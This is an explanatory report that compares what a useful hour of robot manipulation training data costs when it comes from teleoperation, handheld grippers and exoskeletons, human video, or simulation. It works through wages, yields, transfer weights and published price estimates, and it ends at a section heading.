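# What a useful hour of robot training data costs: teleoperation, robot-free capture, human video and simulation compared

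## Four ways to collect robot data, and what a useful hour means

Robot manipulation is the branch of robotics that deals with grasping, moving and using objects. Factory arms have done this for decades by repeating fixed motions. The newer approach uses a policy, a model trained on recorded examples to turn camera images and the robot's own state into robot actions. A company can get these examples in four ways: pay a person to drive the robot, pay a person to do the task with a handheld or worn device, film a person at work, or have a computer generate them. The four methods differ greatly in the price of an hour of data and in how much that hour improves a real robot, so a buyer can't compare them on hourly price alone.

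### How a policy learns, and why the examples are scarce

Roboticists call one recorded performance of a task, from start to finish, a demonstration or an episode. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a task instruction and a series of time steps, each with a camera image, the robot's state (such as its joint positions) and the action the robot took. During training, the model predicts the next action or short run of actions from the image, state and instruction, and its parameters are adjusted to reduce the difference between the prediction and the recording. This is called behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning. The newsletter Construction Physics compares it to training a language model to predict the next piece of a text.

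A robot can fail even when its predictions are good, because a slightly wrong move puts the gripper where no demonstration went, and the next prediction starts from there. The success rate, the share of real-robot trials in which the robot completes the task, is therefore the measure that counts.

Developers of language models could train on text that already existed. According to Construction Physics, GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (word pieces) from the internet, and the research group Epoch AI estimated the total stock of accessible, good text at around 300 trillion tokens in 2024. No comparable public stock pairs video of robots with their motor commands. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) wrote that a person would need some 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a contemporary vision-language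 model, while the largest robot dataset then reported held about one year of data.

The second number is now out of date. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese firm Xiaomi, reports training on more than 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings, or over eleven years of continuous data. Scale AI, a data supplier, told Davison for *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that it had collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data within a year. Goldberg's 100,000 years is still several thousand times larger than either collection, but his comparison does not show whether a robot needs as much data as a language model.

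Ordinary video doesn't fill the gap either. Goldberg counts about 35,000 years of it on YouTube, much of it showing people handling things. But it contains no robot actions, and recovering precise three-dimensional motion from flat images is hard, so somebody has to produce the training data deliberately.

### What each method records

A policy needs robot actions to imitate, and once deployed it will receive images from the robot's own cameras. Contact force also matters when the robot wipes a surface, inserts a part or grips something fragile. The four methods capture these actions, images and forces to different degrees.

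| Method | Robot actions | Contact force | Robot's own camera view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Logged directly | Only if the robot carries force or touch sensors | Yes |
| Robot-free capture | Gripper or hand motion, which software converts | Only if the device carries such sensors | Close, if the device holds its camera as the robot does |
| Human video | None; software estimates them from the hands | None | No: the view is a person's, with human hands in it |
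| Generated demonstration | Exact from a simulator, inferred from a generated video | Approximate from a simulator, absent from a video | Rendered or synthesised |

In teleoperation, a person drives the real robot through a headset, gloves or a "leader" device whose joints the robot copies. The same robot can execute every action in the log. In their survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) rank data sources by how easily they scale and how closely they match a robot. They put teleoperation data at the top for both fidelity and expense, since every hour needs hardware, an operator and scene resets. Pei (2026) points out in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* that operators do not touch the objects, so their demonstrations lack the ways people use contact when they work with their own hands.

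Robot-free capture lets a person feel the object while collecting data without a robot. The person uses a handheld gripper (many follow a design called the Universal Manipulation Interface, or UMI), a glove or an exoskeleton, which measures motion in a form that a robot can copy. The recording includes the gripper's path but not the arm's joint angles. Software must work those out afterwards, for an arm that may not reach everywhere a person can. *Koala Gripper* (2026) describes a wider gap between training data and robot execution than in teleoperation, but a narrower gap between the device and natural human skill. The device does not necessarily record what the person feels. In one system that Pei reviews, where people wore the robot's own hand to collect data, average success over eight tasks fell from about 89% to 70% without the touch signal.

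Human video means first-person film of people working with their own hands. It is easy to record, but a robot can't directly execute what it shows. Lee and colleagues distinguish a visual gap (the film shows a human arm, while the policy will see a robot arm) from an action gap (estimates of hand pose are imprecise, and there is no exact mapping from a human hand to a robot hand with different joints). They add that even a perfect mapping would reproduce the shape of the grip but not how firmly to hold. Engineers therefore convert the film in several steps, which Pei lists: reconstruct the hand in three dimensions, map its motion to the robot's joints, mask or repaint the human hand in the image, correct the physics in a simulator, and train on the result together with robot data. The usefulness of an hour of film depends on this conversion. In one experiment that Pei cites, training directly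 on human video gave a success rate of 0.03, and the full process gave 0.51.

Generated demonstrations come from a physics simulator, a video model or both. Once someone has built the scene and the task, a simulator can produce robot actions, object positions and contacts in parallel, at almost no extra cost per hour. Inaccurate physics limits its use, though. Goldberg judged simulation good for flying and walking but unreliable for manipulation, where an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass. A newer method uses video models. RoboTryOn, built by Lee and colleagues, turns a video of a person into a video of the target robot, and another model infers the action between pairs of frames. These demonstrations start as hours of human filming, so their price has to include both the filming and the generation.

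### Pretraining and post-training

Most current policies are trained in two stages, and an hour of data can be much more useful in one stage than in the other. Pretraining uses a large, mixed dataset to give a model what *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) calls the basic capacity to act. Post-training then uses a smaller dataset to prepare the model for a particular robot or task. The usual example is π0, a policy from the US company Physical Intelligence. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that it was pretrained on about 10,000 hours of data. Its post-training sets ranged from a few hours to over 100 hours of teleoperation per task, according to *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025). According to *Physical AI* (2026), the varied pretraining data helped with robustness and recovery from mistakes, while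 the curated post-training data helped with precision.

Xiaomi used different data sources at different stages of training. It pretrained its model on the 100,000 hours of handheld recordings. It then used about 10,000 hours of data, over 7,200 of them from its own robots, to adapt the model from handheld grippers to robot bodies and from scene descriptions to ordinary instructions. After that, the model needed less than 10 hours of data per task on average to reach a mean success rate of 75% on four difficult new tasks.

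Broad data is not always the most useful. *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026) compared training curricula on two simulated two-armed tasks. Large-scale pretraining on data from many robots gave success rates of 20% and 18%, while post-training on several tasks from the target setting gave 38% and 39%. The comparison covers only one model, and both tasks were seen in training, which is where broad data helps least. *Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that data from other robots and other environments was important for the performance of π0.5, the successor of π0, in homes it had never seen, though the effect of added web data on overall task success was not statistically significant. Any estimate of what an hour of data from a given source is worth therefore has to specify the training stage and the test.

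### The price of a usable hour

The accounting has two steps, and the first covers only money and time. A usable hour is an hour of recorded demonstration that passes quality checks and is ready for training.

**Cost per usable hour = (people × loaded wage + equipment, space and setup per hour) ÷ yield + processing**

The loaded wage is pay plus the employer's spending on taxes, benefits and supervision. The number of people is easy to get wrong. In *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026), a robot demonstration took two people, one to drive the robot and one to reset the robot and the scene, while a human demonstration took one. On the two tasks compared, a robot demonstration used 2.9 and 5.5 times as much labour as a human one.

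Yield is the usable output per hour of collecting, after setup, resets, failed attempts and rejected recordings. Its unit has to match the top line. If the bracket holds the cost of running one station for an hour, yield is usable hours per station-hour, so with two people at the station, a yield quoted per person-hour has to be doubled. A yield quoted per hour of raw footage leaves out the paid time when no camera was running. Published figures can overstate yield. Ye and colleagues' automatic checks marked only 135 of 10,208 hours of existing robot datasets for exclusion, but these datasets contained recordings that teams had already chosen to release. Only a fraction of raw teleoperation data ends up useful for training, as Construction Physics understands it.

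Processing is the cost of labelling, filtering and converting the data, per usable hour. It is often small for teleoperation. For human video, it includes every step from hand reconstruction to corrected robot actions. Simulated data needs hardly any operators, so nearly all of its cost comes from building the scenes and running the computers.

### The transfer weight

The second step asks what the usable hour does for the robot.

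**Cost per useful hour = cost per usable hour ÷ transfer weight**

A useful hour is the amount of data that improves real-robot performance as much as one usable hour of teleoperation on the target robot. A source's transfer weight is the number of useful hours that one hour of its data provides. If a model needs T hours of teleoperation alone to reach some success rate on the real robot, and the same model needs X hours of the other source alone to reach that rate, the weight is T ÷ X. Teleoperation on the target robot has a weight of 1 by definition.

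The closest published counterpart is the "data multiple" that Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) use in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*. They compared two experienced with two inexperienced teleoperators on simulated tasks, so their results don't cover film or gloves, but the same method can be applied to both. They trained policies on sets of 12 to 100 demonstrations, repeating the training with up to 24 random seeds. They then plotted the log-odds of success against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations and calculated the multiple from the horizontal distance between the two fitted lines. On a task of placing a square nut on a rod, the inexperienced group's data had a multiple of 1.55, meaning that about 62 of its demonstrations were needed to match 40 from the experienced group. One demonstration from the inexperienced group was worth 1 ÷ 1.55, or about 0.65, of one from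 the experienced group.

The inexperienced operators' demonstrations also lasted 1.93 times as long, so their data was worth about a third as much per hour (1 ÷ (1.55 × 1.93)). Many robotics papers count demonstrations, but operators are paid by the hour. Applying a per-demonstration weight to hours, or the reverse, can give a result that is wrong by a factor of two.

Calculating the ratio requires fitting lines because experiments seldom produce equal success rates. In *FOMI* (2026), a study of a force-feedback handheld device, 25 teleoperated demonstrations per task gave 70.5% success, while 50 robot-free ones gave 59.1% and 100 gave 78.4%. The number of robot-free demonstrations needed to match teleoperation is between 50 and 100, but the exact estimate depends on the curve used.

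The weight also depends on the test conditions. Guo and colleagues first counted a success only if the policy finished within 25 seconds. When they allowed 100 seconds, the multiple on the nut task fell from 1.55 to 1.11, because policies trained on slow demonstrations could often do the task but needed more time. On a second task, moving a can, it fell only from 1.88 to 1.61. A buyer who cares about throughput therefore has reason to weight the same data differently from one who cares only about completion.

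### Average and marginal weight

T ÷ X is an average weight, which applies when the whole set would come from the other source. Most buyers already own some data and want to know what the next hour adds, so they need the marginal weight. This is the number of extra teleoperation hours that would produce a certain gain in success, divided by the number of extra hours of the other source that would produce the same gain, with both added to the existing set.

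The value a source adds to existing data can be far from its average value when used alone. When Guo and colleagues added 40 demonstrations from inexperienced operators to 40 from experienced ones, the added demonstrations were worth 18.4 experienced ones, or 0.46 each. Used alone, they were worth 0.65 each. Mixing itself reduced the data's value, so a half-and-half set needed 13% more demonstrations than the separate values predict. Multiplying each source's hours by its average weight and summing would have overrated that mixture.

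With human data the error can go in the opposite direction, because the average weight may not exist. If a source never reaches the chosen success rate on its own, there is no X to divide by. In *DexRoam* (2026), human demonstrations alone produced no successes, but adding them to 25 robot demonstrations matched or beat 50 robot demonstrations alone. Giving that human data a weight of zero would make it infinitely expensive, which is wrong. The accurate entry is "undefined alone", followed by the marginal weight and the amount of robot data it was added to.

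A marginal weight can be negative. *Hand2Robot* (2026) started from 20 robot demonstrations per task, which gave 48.3% success over three tasks. Adding 100 human demonstrations raised success to 80.0% with the paper's own conversion method but lowered it to 18.3% with a simpler one. Each condition had only 60 trials, but a fall of 30 points is too large to attribute to chance in the trials. Both methods used the same films, so the weight depends on the processing as well as the film, and a cheaper conversion can cost more than it saves.

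The usefulness of an hour also depends on how much data one already has. The equal-performance idea comes from language models. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured how much extra Python code a model trained from scratch would need to match one pretrained on English text. When Python was scarce, that amount grew as the 0.18 power of the Python available. With ten times as much Python, pretraining therefore replaced only about 1.5 times as many characters, and its benefit relative to the Python available fell more than sixfold. Pretraining even hurt some small models that had plenty of Python. The exponent can't be assumed to hold for robots, but *TacOT* (2026) found a similar pattern there, with extra human demonstrations helping most when robot demonstrations were few.

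### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. A team wants a robot to succeed at a task 70% of the time. The team can reach that rate with 10 usable hours of teleoperation or 50 usable hours of human video.

| | Teleoperation | Human video |
|---|---|---|
| People × loaded wage | 2 × $30 = $60 | 1 × $30 = $30 |
| Equipment, space and setup per hour | $30 | $2 |
| Yield (usable hours per hour of collecting) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
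| Processing per usable hour | $20 | $10 |
| Cost per usable hour | $90 ÷ 0.5 + $20 = $200 | $32 ÷ 0.8 + $10 = $50 |
| Transfer weight at 70% success | 1 | 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 |
| Cost per useful hour | $200 | $250 |

The video costs a quarter as much as teleoperation per usable hour but 25% more per useful hour, so matching $2,000 of teleoperation takes $2,500 of video. The break-even weight is the ratio of the two prices per usable hour, $50 ÷ $200 = 0.25, and the video's weight is slightly below that.

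Now suppose the team already has 5 hours of teleoperation, and adding 10 hours of video also gets it to 70%. The video replaces the 5 missing hours of teleoperation, so its weight is 0.5 and it costs $100 per useful hour, half the price of more teleoperation. If the next 10 hours of video raise success only as much as one more hour of teleoperation would, their weight is 0.1 and they cost $500 per useful hour. Even though an hour of video costs the same in both batches, the team should buy only the first and then go back to teleoperation.

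## Pricing an hour of teleoperation

Most of the cost of teleoperation is people's time, and most of that time produces no recording because operators also reset scenes, repeat failed attempts and wait for repairs. Papers that compare teleoperation with other methods price it at $7.25 to $290 an hour. The lower figure is only a wage, while the higher one is an estimate of all the labour behind an hour of finished data, so a buyer has to add up the individual costs before comparing the two figures.

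### Wages and staffing

American robot companies list operators' base wages in job advertisements. Live in the Future's *It Costs $26.5 Million a Year to Train a Humanoid Robot's Brain* (2026) cites advertisements from two humanoid robot makers, Figure AI at $25–35 an hour and 1X Technologies at $22–31. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026), a paper on generating robot data with a coding agent, found postings from about $22 to $55 and assumed $40. SVRC, the Robotics Center of Silicon Valley, which leases robots and sells data collection, adds 30–40% to the base wage for benefits, payroll tax and equipment, so an operator on $30 an hour costs the employer about $40.

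Chinese wages are much lower, and there is less evidence for them. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026), an article in the newsletter Inside China's Machine, gives 21–26 yuan per shift-hour, or $3.10–3.80 at the exchange rate in *PyRUA-DataFarm*. Live in the Future used $6, a guess based on what machine operators in general earn in Shanghai.

Teleoperating a robot may take one worker or two. Lee and colleagues used two. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot told visiting journalists that each of its 200 machines had at least one collector, with a second person to reset the scene on some tasks. A site in Shandong had 33 collectors for 31 robots. If one person operates the robot and resets the scene, the resets lower the yield but don't add a second wage. A budget that includes both a second worker and a single operator's pauses for resets counts the resets twice.

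### The station

*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the low-cost ALOHA platform at about $20,000 per station. SVRC's *Why Real Robot Data Beats Simulation* gives $15,000–35,000 for a station with leader and follower arms, cameras and a computer. An industrial UR5e arm with a commercial control system costs $60,000–80,000, according to SVRC's *How Much Does Robot Data Collection Cost in 2026?*, while a bare single-arm rig with an open-source design can cost as little as $6,000. Humanoids in China fall within this range. The manufacturer Leju sold 577 in 2025 at an average of 308,100 yuan, about $45,000.

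A $20,000 station costs about $8,200 a year if the purchase price is spread over three years and maintenance costs 7.5% of that price a year (the middle of SVRC's 5–10% range). If it runs for 2,000 hours a year, that is $4 an hour, and a $70,000 station costs $14. Two American workers together cost $80 an hour, which is why people often leave the robot out of the price.

The robot loses value even when it is idle. If the $20,000 station produces only 40 hours of data in a year, the equipment alone costs about $200 per hour of data.

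The published estimates leave out rent. SVRC's allowance of $1,000–10,000 for lighting, fixtures and safety barriers is a setup cost. The example below uses a placeholder rent of $500 a month, or $3 per station-hour.

### How yield drives the price

Lee and colleagues collected about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour, so an hour of data took about 4.3 person-hours. The wages for that hour of data come to $129 at $30 an hour, or $15 at 24 yuan ($3.50) an hour.

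Their pace seems typical of a research laboratory. The two-person station produced 76 demonstrations an hour, each about 22 seconds long. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports 48 seconds of operator time per demonstration, including resets, or 75 demonstrations an hour. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, an episode took 36–65 seconds. But these campaigns were short. The 150 demonstrations in *Real2Sem2Real* took only two hours.

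Production over a whole shift can be much slower. In June 2025 a reporter watched one AgiBot station collect about 200 clips in a day. The company's public dataset, AgiBot World, holds 1,001,552 recordings totaling 2,976 hours, an average of 10.7 seconds each. At that length, 200 clips are about 36 minutes of data from a shift of 7.5 to 9.5 hours.

The average for the whole building was even lower. AgiBot said it had collected over a million clips in roughly nine months. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* divides these among 100 robots, which gives 6.6 minutes per robot per day.

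| Source of the yield | Minutes of data per person-hour | Person-hours per hour of data | Wages at $30 | Wages at $3.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PyRUA-DataFarm*, own log | 18–26 | 2.3–3.3 | $70–98 | $8–11 |
| Lee and colleagues | 14 | 4.3 | $129 | $15 |
| AgiBot, one station | 3.8–4.8 | 13–16 | $380–480 | $44–56 |
| AgiBot, whole site | 0.7–0.9 | 68–86 | $2,000–2,600 | $240–300 |

The wage columns leave out employer costs, review and any later rejections. The last row is an upper limit on labour because it assumes a paid collector stood at every robot on every calendar day. Some robots were probably idle because nobody was there to operate them. A five-day week alone would cut the figure by almost 30%.

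Output per robot has also been low outside AgiBot's first nine months. The same article reports that DeepMind ran 13 robots for 17 months to collect about 130,000 recordings, which comes to 3.5 minutes per robot per day if the recordings were as long as AgiBot's clips. Live in the Future, a weaker, second-hand source, reports that AgiBot made over 4 million recordings between late 2024 and June 2026. Over about 600 days and 100 to 200 robots, that comes to 6 to 12 minutes per robot per day.

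Some of the lost time goes to preparation. SVRC estimates that calibration takes two to four hours per setup change, so a laboratory with five stations and three sets of objects loses 30–60 operator-hours a month. Equipment failures and rebuilding scenes take up more time. According to an article in The Robot Report, operators also work slowly because they can't feel what they touch or judge depth reliably.

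Slow operators can make the yield look better than it is. If an operator is as slow as the inexperienced ones in the experiment by Guo and colleagues but completes as many demonstrations in a shift as a faster operator, the slow operator logs almost twice as many minutes, and the policy learns nothing more from them. A buyer should ask for the number of demonstrations as well as the hours.

### A full price for a US hour

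The following estimate combines the figures above for a two-person station in the United States. Each worker costs $40 an hour, and the station costs $20,000 and runs for 2,000 hours a year. It records 28 minutes of demonstrations an hour, as Lee and colleagues' did. A quarter of the recordings fail review, which leaves 21 usable minutes per hour, a yield of 0.35. Supervision and review cost 45% as much as the operator, and formatting costs $0.30 per demonstration. *PyRUA-DataFarm* uses the same rejection rate, supervision percentage and formatting price.

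| Line | Per station-hour | Per usable hour |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | $40 | $114 |
| Second person for resets | $40 | $114 |
| Station and maintenance | $4 | $12 |
| Space (placeholder) | $3 | $9 |
| Supervision and review | $18 | $51 |
| Formatting, 163 demonstrations | – | $49 |
| **Total** | **$105** | **about $350** |

A separate estimate suggests the review cost is plausible. SVRC's *Why Cost Tracking Matters* prices a quick pass-or-fail check at $0.12–0.42 per demonstration. Getting 163 demonstrations that pass takes about 217 recordings, so checking all of them costs $26–91.

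Every cost except formatting is divided by the yield, so the total rises to about $425 if 40% of recordings fail, the highest failure rate in SVRC's range for a new task. An hour of data would cost about $975 at the AgiBot station's pace, assuming one American worker, an eight-hour shift and no rejections.

The table leaves out one-time costs, which can exceed all other costs in a small project. SVRC estimates that software to ingest and check the data takes $12,000–40,000 of engineering time. At $20,000, that adds $20 per usable hour to a 1,000-hour collection but $400 to a 50-hour one. New operators need 20–40 hours of practice to become consistently good, and SVRC expects to discard 40–60% of their demonstrations from that period. It also advises clients to reserve 30–50% of the original budget to collect more data after the first trained policy reveals gaps.

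### Data factories in China

At Chinese wages, the robot costs more than the labour. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* adds collectors' wages to the price of a Leju humanoid spread over three years. At the pace of the single AgiBot station, an hour of data costs 265–416 yuan in wages and 473 yuan for the robot, a total of 740–890 yuan ($108–130). At the average pace of the whole site, the total is 3,990–4,800 yuan ($580–700). Neither total includes premises, labelling or inspection.

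Buyers pay far less than the higher estimate. Leitech (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reported that real-robot data goes for 500–1,000 yuan ($73–146) an hour. The report was about Maniformer, which sells a robot-free alternative and whose chairman also runs AgiBot's robot-data business, so the range may come from an interested party. *PyRUA-DataFarm* reports a quote within that range, about 800 yuan ($117) an hour for custom teleoperated data, which its team took to mean a usable hour with all services included.

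The newsletter concludes that the factories may be selling at a loss, but the evidence is only suggestive. The estimate applies Leju's price to a site that AgiBot runs with other robots, and assuming a five-year life would cut the robot's share of the cost by 40%. The figure of one million clips is more uncertain. It matches the size of AgiBot World, and the newsletter assumes that this published dataset contains nearly everything the site had collected. If AgiBot recorded much more than it released, the calculation divides the cost of all the recordings by only the released portion, and the true cost per recorded hour is lower.

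Even so, the Chinese market price is poor evidence of what an hour costs to produce. Data-collection customers provided 45% of the revenue from Leju's humanoid line, and its prospectus names municipal development companies and a state research institute among them. A centre equipped with public money can sell below full cost for years. An American buyer may be able to get data at $117 an hour, but shouldn't expect to produce it for that in a new factory, or to get the same price on an order many times larger.

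### Where the $290 comes from

*DemoFoundry* (2026), a paper on generated demonstrations, prices human teleoperation at $290 per usable hour, which it says includes collection and processing overhead. It cites SVRC's post *How Much Does Robot Data Collection Cost in 2026?* for the figure, but neither of two published versions of that post gives an hourly price. The calculation that produces $290 is in an appendix to *PyRUA-DataFarm*, whose team did the calculation with the language model Claude Opus 5.5.

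They used their own log of 100 demonstrations of each of five two-armed tasks, in which operators took 36–65 seconds to record 11–28 seconds of data. They assumed a wage of $40 an hour and took three overhead figures from SVRC's post: 25% of episodes discarded, supervision and review at 45% of the operator's cost, and $0.30 of post-processing per usable episode.

The lowest of their five results can be approximately reproduced by pairing the longest operator time with the longest recording:

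- 65 ÷ 28 = 2.3 operator-hours per recorded hour, or $93 in wages.
- $93 × 1.45 for supervision and review = $135.
- $135 ÷ 0.75 for discarded episodes = $180.
- 129 episodes × $0.30 = $39 for post-processing, which gives about $218.

The published range across the five tasks is $217–358, averaging $286, which the team rounded to $290. Lower and higher assumptions widen the range to $190–520. These figures cover only one operator and exclude the robot, the venue, setup and operator training. The team says it had no verifiable American quote to compare them with.

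The $290 an hour is a research team's estimate of labour cost based on a vendor's ratios, not a price at which the vendor sells data. It excludes hardware, the largest item in SVRC's own breakdown at 40% of the cost per demonstration. Even for simple pick-and-place work, SVRC's total is $3.75 per demonstration, compared with the $2.42 that *DemoFoundry* derives from the hourly figure for a 30-second demonstration.

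SVRC's figures also conflict with each other. It prices a two-armed assembly demonstration at $10 on one page, but gives $54–157 for two-armed or deformable-object tasks on another. It puts an experienced operator's output at 30–60 usable demonstrations an hour on one page and 80–120 simple ones a day on the other. It also advertises custom collection "from $500 per task episode". The figures may describe different kinds of work, but SVRC sells the service that the pages recommend, so its totals deserve less trust than a log of operator time.

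The $290 remains a reasonable estimate of what American labour costs at a laboratory's pace. The full price above is only about 20% higher, although it includes a second worker and a station.

### Comparing published prices

*SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) prices teleoperation at $7.25 per hour of active collection, the lowest figure in the range. That is the US federal minimum wage, and the lowest wage the two humanoid makers advertise is three times as much.

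An hour priced at $7.25 and one priced at $290 could contain identical data. Most of the 40-fold gap comes from what the two teams counted. The higher wage accounts for a factor of 5.5, and counting about three operator-hours per recorded hour accounts for another factor of three. Supervision and discarded episodes together nearly double the result, and post-processing adds roughly a quarter.

| Published figure | Unit | What it covers |
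|---|---|---|
| $7.25 (Wang and colleagues) | Hour of active collection | Wage only |
| $73–146 (Leitech) | Hour of data | Chinese market price |
| $108–130 (*What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*) | Hour of data | Wages and robot at one AgiBot station |
| $117 (*PyRUA-DataFarm*) | Usable hour | Full-service quote in China |
| Below $136 (SVRC) | Hour, late 2025 | Average collection cost |
| $290 (*PyRUA-DataFarm*) | Usable hour | US labour, without robot or venue |
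| $420–1,140 (SVRC, converted) | Usable hour | Managed service, 5,000 demonstrations |

The $136 comes from SVRC's annual report for 2025, in which the company claims a fall from about $340 in early 2024. It is close to the $105 in the US estimate above if it refers to an hour of a station's time, but well under half of the $350 if it refers to an hour of usable data. The last row converts SVRC's price of $7 per demonstration to an hourly price, which depends on whether a demonstration lasts 60 seconds or 22.

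Confusing paid hours with data hours can distort a cost estimate more than choosing the wrong wage. A site with 200 robots that runs eight hours a day, 250 days a year, has 400,000 robot-hours available. It would produce about 30,000 hours of data at the pace of the AgiBot station, and about 8,000 at the average pace of the whole site.

Live in the Future makes a similar mistake when it prices a recording at $0.51 in China and $2.55 in the United States. It multiplies 200 operators by 17 hours a day, which is more likely to be how long the site is open than how long each operator works. It then divides the wage bill by a claimed output of 40,000 recordings a day, but at that rate the 4 million recordings it credits to AgiBot would have taken 100 days, not a year and a half. The first error raises the price and the second lowers it, so the result isn't reliable even as a lower limit.

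Staff numbers alone are not enough to work out how many paid hours each hour of data takes. Ma and colleagues list 50 collectors and 12 months of work for DROID, a widely used academic dataset of 350 hours, or seven hours per collector. If all 50 had worked full-time, each hour of data would have taken nearly 300 paid hours, but the headcount doesn't show how much of the year they spent collecting. AgiBot World's published figures, 100 robots and 2,976 hours, have the same limitation.

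Prices also differ in how much checking they include. At the Shandong site, a 30-second take that meets the standard counts as 30 seconds towards the collector's daily quota, and a failed take doesn't count. A seller that charges for everything recorded can quote a lower hourly price for the same work. With 40% of the recordings unusable, $117 per recorded hour becomes $195 per usable hour, excluding the cost of finding the bad ones.

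## Pricing and testing data from handheld grippers, gloves and exoskeletons

Recording people without a robot removes the most expensive machine and usually the second worker. A usable hour from a handheld gripper costs about $210 in the United States, according to the estimate below, compared with $350 for teleoperation. But when one team compared the two methods on four tasks, it used about three times as many hours of handheld data as teleoperation data to reach the same success rate.

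### From a handheld gripper to robot actions

Chi, Xu and colleagues published open plans for the UMI gripper in *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024). The gripper is 3D-printed, weighs 780 grams, and has soft fingers, a trigger and a GoPro camera.

The robot has the same fingers and camera, mounted in the same position, so its images look almost identical to the collector's. A fisheye lens covers 155 degrees, and two small mirrors at the edges of the picture add viewpoints that help the policy judge depth. When the researchers cropped the images to the view of an ordinary camera, success at placing a cup on a saucer fell from 20 out of 20 to 11 out of 20.

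Software then uses SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) to reconstruct the gripper's path from changes in the image and readings from the camera's motion sensor. The collector first films the scene to build a map, and the software locates each demonstration within it. Markers on the fingers show how far the gripper is open.

The path is in the map's coordinates, which a robot can't use directly, so Chi and colleagues express each target position relative to where the gripper is when the policy makes its prediction. When positions were measured from the robot's base instead, the robot completed the cup task in only 5 of 20 attempts, probably because of calibration errors. The robot also has delays that the handheld device lacks, so the software sends commands early. Without that correction, success at tossing objects into bins fell from 87.5% to 57.5%.

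If the position of the robot's base is known, the software can check each path against the arm's reach and speed and discard demonstrations the robot couldn't follow.

### Gloves and exoskeletons

A gripper recording describes the hand with one number, the width of the opening. A robot hand with twenty joints needs the motion of every finger, which a glove or a hand exoskeleton such as *DexUMI* (2025) can capture. Data from an exoskeleton with the same joints as the robot hand needs little conversion, but Pei notes that it usually needs more before a different hand can use it.

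An arm exoskeleton records the elbow and shoulder as well. For *AirExo-2*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a two-armed frame with the same dimensions and joints as their robot. Sensors measure the joint angles directly, so the software doesn't have to infer them from images. Its average position error was 1.7 mm, compared with 8.9 mm for the UMI gripper in the same test.

AirExo-2 uses an external camera, so its footage shows a person wearing an exoskeleton. Software erases both, fills in the background and draws the robot in their place. On a toy-collection task, skipping this step cut the success rate from 90% to 52.5%.

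Earlier exoskeleton data needed some teleoperation data alongside it. *Low-Cost Exoskeletons for Learning Whole-Arm Manipulation in the Wild*, which introduced the first AirExo, added three minutes of teleoperation. *HumanoidExo* (2025) extends the method to a humanoid's whole body and reports complex skills learned with as few as five robot demonstrations.

### The price of an hour

The most obvious saving is on equipment. *AoE*, a 2026 paper promoting a phone mount that costs under $20, compares the cost of equipping one collector for each method. Its teleoperation figure assumes industrial arms. *What Is UMI?*, by AgileX, which sells a handheld system, gives a lower teleoperation figure.

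| Equipment for one collector | Price |
|---|---|
| UMI-style gripper | $371 in parts (Chi and colleagues); $300–800 (*AoE*); about $800 (AgileX) |
| Headsets and motion-capture gloves | Over $2,000 (*AoE*) |
| Two-armed exoskeleton, without camera | $600 (Fang and colleagues) |
| Teleoperation platform | Over $20,000 (AgileX); over $50,000 (*AoE*); about $60,000 (Fang and colleagues) |

The price differences between the cheaper devices hardly matter when spread over many hours. Two grippers that cost $800 each and last only 1,000 hours add $1.60 to the cost of an hour, so nearly all the cost is again wages and processing.

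In a 15-minute test on the cup task, Chi and colleagues found that people collected demonstrations more than three times as fast with the handheld gripper as by teleoperation, including time for resets and robot faults. AgileX gives the rates as 111 and 35 demonstrations an hour. On the tossing task, teleoperation produced no successful demonstrations. Bare hands were faster than the gripper on both tasks, and about twice as fast on the cup task.

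The gripper's threefold advantage is partly due to the slow teleoperation it was compared with. The teleoperator steered the arm with a space mouse, a desktop knob. The two laboratories described earlier recorded about 75 teleoperated demonstrations an hour on their own tasks, although one of them needed two people. The gripper is only about 1.5 times as fast as that per station.

In a longer campaign, three people recorded 1,400 cup demonstrations at 30 locations in 12 person-hours, or 117 per person-hour. That is slightly faster than the single-location test, so the 12 hours probably exclude travel. A collector working full shifts would probably be slower, as AgiBot's teleoperators were.

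Some recordings fail in processing. *HiFi-UMI* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system run by Simple AI that has collected over 20,000 hours of recordings. Its software reconstructs the path of 98% of recordings, and 98% of those replay successfully on a simulated robot, so about 96% pass both checks. This yield is measured per recording rather than per paid hour.

This estimate uses the same wage, supervision, rejection and formatting assumptions as the teleoperation estimate. One person makes 117 recordings an hour, each lasting 16.7 seconds, the average in Simple AI's collection. A quarter fail review, which leaves 24 usable minutes from each hour of work, a yield of 0.41.

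| Line | Per person-hour | Per usable hour |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | $40 | $98 |
| Grippers | $2 | $5 |
| Supervision and review | $18 | $44 |
| Formatting, 216 demonstrations | – | $65 |
| **Total** | **$60** | **about $210** |

If only 4% of recordings failed, the price would be about $180. Pace matters more, since at half the assumed speed an hour would cost about $360, about as much as teleoperation. This estimate is rougher than the $350 estimate for teleoperation because it combines one team's pace with another's clip length and leaves out travel, rent and the computing needed for tracking. In China, at $3.50 an hour, the operator's wage would add only about $9 per usable hour.

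At $210 against $350, a handheld hour has to replace at least 0.6 hours of teleoperation to be worth buying on price alone.

Pei cites press reports of companies collecting 270,000 to more than 500,000 hours of data from wearable devices, and about ten million glove episodes in homes. If the glove episodes were as short as Simple AI's, they would total about 46,000 hours.

### Tests against teleoperation

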